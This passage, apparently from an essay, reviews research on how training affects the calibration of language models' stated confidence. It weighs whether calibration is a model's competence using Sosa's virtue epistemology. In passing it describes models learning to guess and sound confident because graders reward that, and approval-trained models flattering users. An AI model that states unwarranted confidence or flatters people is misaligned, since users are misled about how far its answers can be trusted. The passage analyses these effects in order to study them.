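Raters can also affect how confident a model sounds. If they tend to choose "It was Ethel Smyth" over "It was probably Ethel Smyth", a reward model will learn to score the plain statement higher, and the language model will learn to leave out "probably". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a study by Leng and colleagues (2025) in which reward models often favoured confident replies whether or not they were correct. Training with such reward models could make a model's wording more confident without changing its information about the answer.

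The tests that developers use to compare models create a similar incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, drawing on Kalai and colleagues, explains that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore gives a model about a 1 in 365 chance of a point that it couldn't earn by admitting ignorance. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain nearly three points on average and make about 997 false statements.

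Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. For example, if a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, answering would raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right were above 75%. At an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

The argument from incentives explains well why models guess, but it explains less well why their probabilities are miscalibrated. A student who fills in every blank on an exam may still know which answers are guesses. The grading rule would damage calibration only if training to guess also changed the model's other signs of confidence, and the argument does not show that it does.

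### Rescaling and retraining

The easiest repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities using a single number fitted to questions with known answers. This never changes which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But the best temperature for one set of questions may be wrong for another.

Jin and colleagues tested this on four tuned chat models with multiple-choice questions. In the table, "similar questions" means they fitted the repair on the same kind of questions as the test, and "other questions" means they fitted it on a general collection of questions and instructions. The figures are ECE.

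| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling, similar questions | Temperature scaling, other questions | Calibration-aware tuning, other questions | Bilevel method, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

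Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed more than 80% of the calibration error for Llama and Mistral and about half of it for Vicuna and OLMo when the questions were similar, but it made two of the models worse when the questions were different.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, changes the model's weights instead. It groups questions by the model's confidence, calculates its accuracy in each group, trains the model to move its confidence towards that accuracy, and repeats. Alongside this, it trains the model on the right answers. Xiao and colleagues report that this reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. They also warn that tuning a model further to raise its accuracy can eventually make perfect calibration impossible.

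Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that paper, got much worse results from the same method. Even on similar questions, the ECE of all four models stayed near 0.24. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points in these tests, so the models may have entered the range Xiao and colleagues warned about, though Jin and colleagues do not establish this.

Their own proposal is bilevel optimisation, which links two training problems. The inner problem trains the model to give the right answers under adjustable settings that work like a separate temperature for each token. The outer problem chooses the settings that spread the model's probabilities most widely. They reason that tuned models are usually too confident, so spreading out their probabilities should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, while the inner problem keeps the model from forgetting the answers.

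On unfamiliar questions, this method lowered the ECE of all four models. Mistral's ECE improved the most, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Mistral and Llama varied a good deal between training runs. On similar questions, temperature scaling calibrated every model better.

The supervised tuning by Xie and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, with better accuracy and discrimination. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct solutions. When they used reference solutions for mathematics instead, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. But they tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other subjects.

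Another fix, which requires no training, is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how likely it is to be right, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes brought a tuned model's calibration close to that of its base version, or made it better.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can use a proper scoring rule as part of its reward. Damani and colleagues proposed one such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the RLCR reward as a combination of correctness and a Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. One natural form of the reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared difference between q and the outcome.

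Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by stating a confidence q equal to the chance p that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for correctness alone, the stated confidence would not affect it.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested RLCR and two similar methods on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. ECE and the Brier score improved during training, but AUROC fell. The models' confidence matched their accuracy better overall but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This moved them toward model B, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.75.

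One likely reason is that the models tried too few confidence values. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If a model gives "95%" in nearly every attempt at a question, training has no chance to reinforce "60%", even when "60%" would have received a higher reward. A supervised stage before the reinforcement learning doubled the number of different confidence values that the models tried for each question. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC then all improved markedly, with no loss of accuracy.

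In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as a reward to train models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Most of the preferences came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing varied personas. For Qwen 2.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated probabilities fell from 0.185 to 0.102, compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling applied to its token probabilities. For Gemma 2, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than the Brier reward (0.083 against 0.088) but a worse Brier score (0.122 against 0.095). A logarithmic reward, which is also a proper scoring rule, did worse than the Brier reward on both models.

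These experiments show that reinforcement learning does not have to damage calibration. Its effect depends on what determines the reward and how many levels of confidence the model tries. The experiments do not show that a model trained this way would be calibrated about unrelated subjects, such as history or law.

### Leading models in 2026

Developers of the leading models publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All of them gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. The review was meant as an illustration, so it may have missed isolated cases. It names OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow.

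Independent researchers can measure stated confidence, but they usually cannot compare a tuned model with its base model, because many companies do not release the base model. *ConfidenceBench* can therefore rank the 15 leading models it tested but cannot show how tuning changed them. The experiment in which GPT-5.2 was more confident in answers that appeared as its own cannot show the effect of tuning either.

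*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, on tasks such as rating how funny an edited headline is. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on the headline task had an expected calibration error of 0.270. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into probabilities, reduced the error to 0.008 using 1,000 labelled examples. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.130.

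After Platt scaling, however, the Brier score was still 0.233, even though almost no calibration error remained. Since base-rate uncertainty is never more than 0.25, resolution was at most about 0.02, slightly less than model A's. The corrected confidence was therefore of little use for telling which ratings were right.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics problems and overconfident on harder ones. Reporting a single average for both could make a model look better calibrated than it was on either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists training on right-or-wrong rewards, a common method for reasoning models, as degrading calibration on unfamiliar problems.

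### What tuned models can still tell apart

Tuning might destroy a model's information about which of its answers are right, or it might preserve that information and only distort the model's confidence. Model C is an example of distortion, because its confidence is too high but ranks answers exactly as well as model A's. The available measurements suggest that distortion is the larger effect, but they don't rule out some loss of information, because none of these studies reports discrimination for the same model before tuning and after each stage of it.

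The confidence of tuned models clearly still contains much useful information. The five tuned models that Xie and colleagues tested had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, better than model A's 0.70, although their average ECEs ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Rescaling can also remove most of the miscalibration on familiar questions, and moving an answer into the user's message can improve calibration without changing the weights. If tuning had made confidence uninformative, these repairs could at best have produced a model like B.

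Distortion can still make confidence much less useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original tuned model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the retrained model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for all of them.

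Some of the rise in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 may be new learning, because supervised tuning used questions with known answers and trained the model to judge its own replies. The rise therefore does not prove that the original model already had the finer distinctions. To show that preference tuning had only hidden this information, one would need to find it in the preference-tuned model without teaching it again.

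*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that RLHF preserves the ranking of answers while destroying calibration. In its test on 790 questions, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but AUROC was only 0.599. Without the AUROC from before tuning, we cannot tell whether RLHF preserved a weak ranking or weakened a better one. The Brier score after rescaling was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

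Some training does appear to destroy information. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, DPO lowered average AUROC only slightly, from 0.806 to 0.785, but on school mathematics problems AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the same problems, ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 and accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8%. The model became more accurate and better calibrated by the usual measures, but its confidence became a much poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong.

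## Calibration as a competence of the model

An overconfident tuned model may have lost the ability to judge its answers, or it may still have the ability but be unable to use it in its current condition. Sosa's account of competence allows for both possibilities because it distinguishes a skill from the conditions needed to exercise it.

### Seat, shape and situation

A good driver who gets drunk still knows how to drive. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, quotes a passage in which Sosa divides the competence to drive into three parts:

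- The seat is the lasting basis of the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body. Drivers keep it while drunk or asleep.
- The shape is the condition the driver is in, such as being awake, sober and alert.
- The situation is the surroundings, such as the road surface and the light.

A driver needs the right seat, shape and situation for what Sosa calls complete competence. The drunk driver lacks the right shape and the sober driver on ice lacks the right situation, but both have the seat. Carter explains that we test for the seat by asking whether someone would drive reliably enough in proper shape and a proper situation. How they would drive on a slick road while short of oxygen is irrelevant.

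Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, applies the same division to answering questions. To judge whether they can answer correctly, people have to consider their skill with such questions, whether they are alert and sober, and circumstances such as their distance from the object.

Someone has to decide which shapes and situations count as proper. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa wrote in 1981 of a person's "normal state and surroundings", and argued in 2010 that the proper conditions depend partly on those in which a society values good performance. For example, we judge eyesight by how well people see when they are sober and the light is good, because those are the conditions in which we care how well they see. Defenders of calibration can use this idea to choose the conditions for a language model, rather than simply picking the ones in which it does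 well.

### Fitting the scheme to a model

None of these works applies the scheme to language models. The following mapping is a proposal.

| Part | Driver | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Skill in the brain and body | The weights |
| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | Chat format, sampling temperature, tuned state |
| Situation | Road and light | Kind of question |

Temperature fits the scheme best. If a model is calibrated at a temperature of 1 and a user lowers the temperature, the model gives its favoured answers more often, but those answers are no more likely to be true. The model becomes overconfident although its weights have not changed, and the user can reverse this by resetting the temperature, much as a drunk driver recovers by sobering up.

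The chat format is harder to classify. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, describes shape as the agent's overall intrinsic state and situation as the external circumstances. Chat-format markers are part of the text the network receives, so they seem closer to situation than to shape. Even temperature is external if the performer is the network alone, since the surrounding software applies it. But neither the format nor the temperature belongs to the seat, so a model could keep its seat when either changes.

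The tuned state is harder to classify, because tuning changes the weights and does not wear off. The tuned state counts as shape only if the weights still contain whatever made the base model calibrated. Otherwise tuning has changed the seat, and the tuned model is more like a driver with a brain injury than a drunk driver.

Sosa's social criterion also counts against defenders here. Almost everyone uses tuned models in a chat format, so these are the conditions people care about. A defender who cites good calibration at a temperature of 1, in plain text, with five worked examples in the prompt, may be describing something like a driver who is excellent when sober but is never sober. The defender can reply that a man who has been drunk for thirty years might still have the skill he learned at twenty. That seems right, but it shows only that the model may have the seat of the competence, the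 underlying skill. People who rely on a model's confidence need the complete competence, as a driver's passengers do.

### The deflationary argument

The mapping assumes that there is a competence to locate. The deflationary view denies this, and its central argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration is a property of a population of answers.
2. A competence is a property of a performer, and it explains the performer's successes.
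3. A summary of a performer's successes does not explain them.
4. So calibration is not a competence. At most, it is evidence of one.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 2 follows Sosa. Premise 3 is plausible too. If a model gave 50 answers at 70% confidence and got 35 right, calling it calibrated describes the match between its confidence and its accuracy but doesn't explain it, just as a batsman's high average doesn't explain why he scores runs.

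A defender of competence should accept this argument, because it does not establish the deflationary view. An archer's hit rate is also a property of a population, namely her shots. Something in her body and training explains why she hits the target, and the hit rate is our evidence for it. Every kind of reliability is a frequency when we measure it, and it counts as competence when that frequency has the right kind of basis in the performer.

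The deflationist can then ask what the basis of the competence is. We can assume that an archer's skill has a basis, because we know roughly how practice improves aim. But a mortality table can be calibrated without any skill of its own, and model B needed only one number, 0.75, which it gave to every answer. A defender can't just point to the weights, because everything a network does depends on them, including its mistakes. The defender has to find something more specific that raises the model's confidence when its answer is likely to be right and lowers it when the answer is likely to be wrong.

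Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, imply that calibration is not a competence of the model. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, with probabilities learned from data. They write that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", because the model draws both from the same distribution. Changing the temperature only reshapes that distribution.

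The software samples true and false sentences in the same way, but experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside the network distinguishes them. Millière and Buckner explain that if researchers can read some information from a network's activity, this shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the information and see whether the behaviour changes. In one case they describe, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing the matching verb.

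### Parts of the network that set confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of intervention to study how models adjust next-token probabilities. It examined "entropy neurons", final-layer units that have unusually large weights but barely favour any token over another. Training usually shrinks weights that aren't useful, so their large weights suggested that these neurons had some other function.

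Just before a network computes its raw scores for each token, it rescales its internal state, a long list of numbers, to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds to parts of the state that have almost no effect on the scores. This makes the state larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything in it, including the parts that do affect the scores. Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the neuron's contribution halves the scores, the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27. The same token stays on top but has a lower probability, as it would at a higher temperature.

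To see when a model uses these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. Models predict repeated text with great confidence. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repeat, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. Pretraining should encourage this kind of hedging, because log loss is very high for confident mistakes.

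The researchers also found "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. An uncertain model tends to fall back on those frequencies, as a forecaster with no other information might predict the average rainfall.

These findings partly meet the deflationist's demand. The neurons are specific parts of the network, they respond to the text, and interfering with them changes the model's confidence in the expected direction. But they regulate confidence about the next token, which differs from confidence that a claim is true. Stolfo and colleagues studied models of up to 7 billion weights and found that the effects varied across models.

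*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions suggesting that a model forms its confidence near the end of its answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked to state it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to particular circuits, groups of connected components that raise the scores of high-confidence words relative to low-confidence ones. Much the same circuits appeared on different datasets, and suppressing or steering them substantially improved calibration.

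*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models also contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy but hardly use it when they state their confidence. The researchers represented the accuracy information and the stated confidence as directions in the network's internal state, and the two were almost at right angles. Reading the accuracy signal and steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

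*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is less encouraging about what models know. It reports an internal representation of confidence, present just before the model answered, that accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. The model used these confidence signals to decide when to decline to answer. But the representation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the calibrated measure's 0.62, so it was no better a guide to correctness than the measures already available.

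The last two findings may be compatible. An estimate of accuracy can be well calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, as model B shows. If the hidden signal is like this, a model has a basis for calibration but only a modest one for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Masked or lost

Tuning might mask a model's ability to give calibrated confidence without removing it, just as a drunk driver needs no new lessons once he is sober. Researchers can test for this by removing some disturbance without giving the model any information about which answers are right. If good calibration returns, tuning had only masked the ability. If researchers have to supply that information, they may be teaching the ability again.

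By this test, the improvement from moving an answer into the user's message is a sign of masking. Temperature scaling and supervised tuning are more ambiguous because both use questions with known answers.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for the ability inside the models. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and averaged each model's internal states over the true statements and over the false ones. The difference between the two averages gives a "truthfulness direction", which was very similar before and after tuning. A probe built from the base Llama model's direction used the tuned model's internal states to classify statements correctly 81% to 99% of the time, depending on the topic. A probe built from the tuned model's own direction was correct 82% to 99% of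 the time.

Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's internal state also pushed its verdict from "TRUE" toward "FALSE" or the reverse. On a scale where 1 is a complete change, the effect was between 0.66 and 0.90, and the tuned model's own direction did about as well. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal during tuning, so the method does not find similarity everywhere.

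This is good evidence that tuning leaves some of the basis for discrimination in place. It is weaker evidence about calibration, since knowing that Seattle is not in France does not require any degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues also found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in the base and tuned models, and concluded that these neurons could not explain the difference in confidence. But they identified the neurons by their outgoing weights, and tuning could have changed how strongly each neuron responds to a given text. They leave the cause of the difference to future work.

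In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare how well the same model's confidence separates right from wrong answers before and after tuning, which the tuning studies did not do. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets. For each question they collected 12 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, treating more variation as less confidence. They either took all 12 answers from one wording of the question or split them among several paraphrases. The table gives the AUROC, which the paper calls calibration.

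| Dataset | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's confidence was clearly worse than the base model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. Using six wordings closed about half the gap on both datasets and barely improved the base model. Nobody told the chat model which answers were right, so the ability it regained seems to have been masked. The rest might be lost, or a different procedure might recover it.

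A competence should also not depend on whether someone asks "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" or "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". Cox and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in answers came from changing the wording. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, compared with about 17% expected for a model unaffected by wording. The chat model was more sensitive to wording in every comparison, but the base model was sensitive too. The paper's remark that base models like this one "generalize well" from wordings to questions therefore seems generous.

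The study's findings may not apply to newer models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have changed their tuning methods since then. The two versions also gave different answers, so part of the gap may come from differences in which questions they got right. A model tuned to give its best answer every time will show less variation whether or not it has lost information.

### Three tuned models

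The verdict on a tuned model depends on what remains of its ability to rank its answers.

Suppose a tuned model is like model C, which is overconfident but ranks its answers as well as model A. It is like someone who can put ten parcels in order of weight but says each is two kilos heavier than it is. Its ability to rank is intact and plainly visible. Its ability to give the right figure is masked if the network still holds a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to report it, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* claims, and lost if the network holds no such estimate. If the ability is masked, this model most resembles the drunk driver.

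Suppose an engineer repairs the same model by fitting one temperature to questions with known answers. The model's ranking of right and wrong answers is still almost entirely its own, because a single temperature contains no information about which questions are hard. But the good calibration is now weak evidence about the model, because the engineer supplied the correction. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) points out that a uniform rescaling moves every prediction in the same direction, so it cannot both raise confidence where it is too low and lower it where it is too high. When the kind of question changes, the engineer, not the model, has to notice that the old temperature no longer fits.

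A third model no longer ranks its answers, and it is more natural to say that this model has lost the competence. The model that Xie and colleagues trained with DPO moved in this direction on school mathematics, where its discrimination got worse even as its calibration improved. By calibration error alone, the competence would appear to have grown. The conclusion that it was lost is still provisional, because a network might rank its answers internally without showing it. Researchers would have to probe the same model before and after tuning to find out.

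### Whose competence it is after a correction

Sosa says that some ways of acquiring a disposition prevent it from being a competence. Carter quotes his examples of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose drugs improved his shape, and the baseball player Alex Rodriguez, whose drugs improved his seat. Both became more likely to succeed, but Sosa denies that their enhanced dispositions were competences. Carter also cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's remark that as the role of enhancement grows, our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. Similarly, one might admire the engineer rather than the rescaled model.

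Carter adds that not every drug counts, because an antidepressant that returns someone to normal functioning is a treatment, and Sosa's examples concern people who go beyond normal functioning. A temperature that returns a tuned model to the calibration of its base version also looks like a treatment. The distinction is hard to apply any further, though, because a language model has no healthy natural state. Developers gave it all its abilities, including the calibration it had after pretraining.

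Carter's own starting point is more useful. A correct belief manifests your competence only if your own cognitive abilities are in some significant way responsible for its being correct. If a benevolent demon made you believe a truth, we could change your abilities in any way and you would still be right. Carter accepts that this test needs refining, but it distinguishes the cases above fairly well. If we scrambled the rescaled model's ranking, its confidence would no longer separate good answers from bad ones, so its success at separating them depends on the model. If we replaced model B's knowledge with different knowledge that gave the same overall accuracy, its constant 0.75 would be just as well calibrated.

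The refinement Carter considers comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. They require that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and belong to the agent. On their definition, people own a mechanism only if they reasonably see themselves as the source of what it does and as fair targets of praise and blame. A language model would probably fail that condition, but so would a toddler who recognises a dog, and reliabilists want to count the toddler's eyesight as a competence.

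The requirement of responsiveness is easier to transfer, and it helps with a puzzle about where a correction is located. Dividing a network's raw scores by a fitted temperature gives the same probabilities as dividing its final layer of weights by the same temperature. An engineer could therefore move the correction into the weights, and so into the supposed seat, without changing any answers. It would be strange if this turned the engineer's correction into the model's competence. An entropy neuron differs from the correction in that its activity varies with the text, while the fitted temperature is the same for every question.

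*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* notes that some methods predict a different temperature for each input. These methods make the case harder, because the component that sets the temperature does respond to the question. If that component is a separate module trained on the model's past results, it is most natural to attribute the competence to the model and the module together, since removing the module would leave the model as overconfident as before.

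## Aptness: accuracy that comes from competence

A skilled performer can still succeed by luck. So even if calibrated confidence is a competence, it may not explain why the model was right about Ethel Smyth. Sosa's idea of aptness is an account of when a competence explains a particular success.

### The archer and the two gusts

Sosa (2010), in *Knowing Full Well*, judges an archer's shot in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. If a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back onto the bull's-eye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust.

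Sosa (2008) explains in *Knowing full well* that the windblown shot can still show skill, because the arrow left the bow with an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. We can therefore judge the skill at the moment of release, but to judge aptness we must also know about the rest of the flight.

Sosa treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth. It is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if its truth manifests that competence. For Sosa, animal knowledge is apt belief. A review of his later book *Epistemic Explanations* quotes a slightly looser formula, in which an achievement reaches its end "sufficiently through competence", and this seems to allow for a little luck.

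A belief can also be apt when the competence behind it is fragile. Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, discusses someone who sees a red surface in white light. A prankster controls both the surface and the light, and could just as easily have shown a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa holds that the belief that the surface is red is still apt, because the light was in fact good. By the same reasoning, a language model's confidence could be apt when a user asks a question in plain text, even if the chat format would have made the model overconfident.

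### What a language model aims at

Aptness requires an attempt, since an arrow that nobody aimed can't hit its target through skill. This strengthens Ohlhorst's argument that language models aim at plausible text and so have at best a practical virtue. By this he means a disposition to serve some purpose excellently, as a sharp knife does.

In Sosa's terms, a model's answer could then be apt as plausible text without being apt as an answer, because Sosa judges a performance by its own aim, however pointless. In one of his examples, a marksman who draws a circle in the sand at his feet and shoots it has made an accurate shot, though not a valuable one.

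Ohlhorst nonetheless favours Sosa's account for neural networks, because it requires only that the exercise of a disposition explain the success, so the system doesn't have to deliberate. The account also covers traits such as curiosity without appealing to motives. Sosa calls these auxiliary competences, which help reliable faculties work, as climbing a mountain lets someone with good eyesight see more. Ohlhorst's AI example is a plugin that makes ChatGPT check its reply against Wikipedia before giving it. In a short abstract, *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, he adds that statistical models resemble the fast, automatic part of human thought, and that reliabilists call its reliable processes, such as face recognition, virtues.

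Ohlhorst's two views are consistent, because a framework can suit a system that has the wrong target. To answer him, a defender of the competence view has to show that language models can aim at truth in a sense Sosa would accept.

Sosa's heartbeat example showed that an aim need not be an intention. He says that a thermostat has an aim too, although the aim doesn't motivate it or give it reasons. He would credit a bridge with surviving a storm if it survived because it was strong, but not if the storm died down just in time. He thinks some beliefs are closer to heartbeats than to archery, because they guide us without our having set out to answer a question.

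Perception is another case where success doesn't depend on an intention. Littlejohn points out in *The Truth in Gnosticism* that, on many theories of visual experience, an experience can be accurate and apt. He imagines a child who sees every dog as dangerous and then meets a cute, fluffy dog that really is dangerous. The child's experience is accurate but not apt, because nothing distinctive about this dog produced it. Littlejohn doubts that experiences represent the world in this way, but anyone who accepts these theories can say that an experience succeeds or fails even though nobody was trying to have it.

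### What training gives a model to do

If aims can be functions, we need to know what a language model's function is. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) offer an account of functions that applies to machines. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. They reject accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or good character because they think these are modelled too closely on people.

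Some functions come from a history of success and positive feedback. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Choi explains in *The Trustworthiness of AI* that Simion and Kelp also recognise design functions, and that a function of either kind creates an obligation. A machine can have either kind of function without intending anything.

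None of these philosophers discusses the stages of a language model's training, but we can extend the account to those stages. Training is a history of success and feedback, and what counts as success differs from stage to stage. Success means predicting the next token in pretraining, getting the answer right when developers reward answers that match a known solution, and winning approval when they reward replies that people prefer. By this reasoning, a model trained for approval that flatters its users may be working exactly as it should, given its history.

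Ohlhorst's objection is therefore strongest against base models and models tuned for approval, but weak against a model trained on correct answers, at least for the kinds of question used in training. The objection is also weak for confidence if the reward includes a Brier score, because training then selects partly for accurate probabilities.

A defender can also distinguish the function of a whole model from the functions of its parts. Hearts survived because they helped animals live and reproduce, but we say that a heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how it helped. If some part of a network reduced the prediction loss by working out which answer was right, then working out right answers would be that part's function, even though the model as a whole was trained on text.

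This reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. If the training text contains a new sum, the network can't predict the next token by recalling what people usually write there, so it has to work out the answer. But it can predict the name of an opera's composer by storing what writers say, and its loss doesn't depend on whether they are right. The model's aim could then be truth in arithmetic and plausible text in music history.

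Models tuned for approval have a related problem. Littlejohn imagines a woman in a machine that feeds her whatever experiences its programmers think will make her happy. She comes to believe that her sister has just handed in her thesis. This happens to be true, but she is not in touch with the facts. Now suppose a chatbot praises a student's thesis because students like praise. If the thesis is good, the reply is true but not apt. But when such a model gives a true answer, this need not be a coincidence, because people often prefer correct answers when they can check them.

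Design functions complicate matters, since developers usually also want an assistant to be accurate. Simion and Kelp argue that a cancer-diagnosis system that can't recognise ordinary tumours is still supposed to recognise them, even if its design plan left them out. By the same reasoning, an assistant trained for approval may still be supposed to give true answers. But this would only show that it has the aim of giving true answers. For its successes to be apt, a competence at giving true answers must also explain them.

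Ohlhorst reports a criticism by Carter and Rune Nyrup that functions like these are narrow, so a system that fulfils them is not trustworthy in general. An aim acquired from mathematics problems might likewise not extend to law. But Ohlhorst also suggests that a system could have an unused function. A system excellently suited to classifying minerals would have an epistemic virtue even if nobody ever thought of using it for that. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his argument about language models. If suitability is enough, a model that judges its own answers well could have an epistemic virtue even if its training aimed only at plausible text.

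### A stricter definition

Fierro and colleagues set a higher standard. Drawing mainly on Zagzebski, they say that a model has virtue knowledge of a proposition if the proposition is true, the model believes it, and the cause of its belief is "motivated only by truthfulness". They count a model as believing a proposition if its confidence in the proposition is high compared with the alternatives.

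They illustrate the role of luck with an example from Zagzebski that resembles the two gusts. A conscientious judge follows every proper procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. Then somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man goes to prison. The judge acted virtuously and the outcome is just, but the judge's virtue did not cause it.

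Unlike Sosa's account, this definition requires a motive. A heart has a function but no motive, so having a function isn't enough to satisfy the definition if we take it literally. The word "only" makes the definition demanding for people too. A pupil who learns the date of a battle just to pass an exam would not have virtue knowledge, although Sosa could count the pupil's belief as apt.

Fierro and colleagues propose tests that are less strict than their definition. They suggest tracing an answer to the training data and using a probe to check whether the network distinguishes reliable from unreliable data. They also hope that researchers will learn to tell recall from guessing inside a network. These tests check for a reliable source and a process that uses it, which is close to what Sosa requires, and a model could pass them without having any motive.

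The same paper includes a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about 36% computer scientists. They rated how much they agreed with five definitions of knowledge and answered questions about whether language models know anything.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the virtue definition | 62% | 57% |
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
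| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The virtue definition was the most popular of the five among philosophers, and tied for first with justified belief among computer scientists. Both groups liked it about equally, so it can't explain why they disagreed so much about language models. A more likely explanation is their disagreement over defining knowledge as true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. The groups were small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

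### How a credence can succeed

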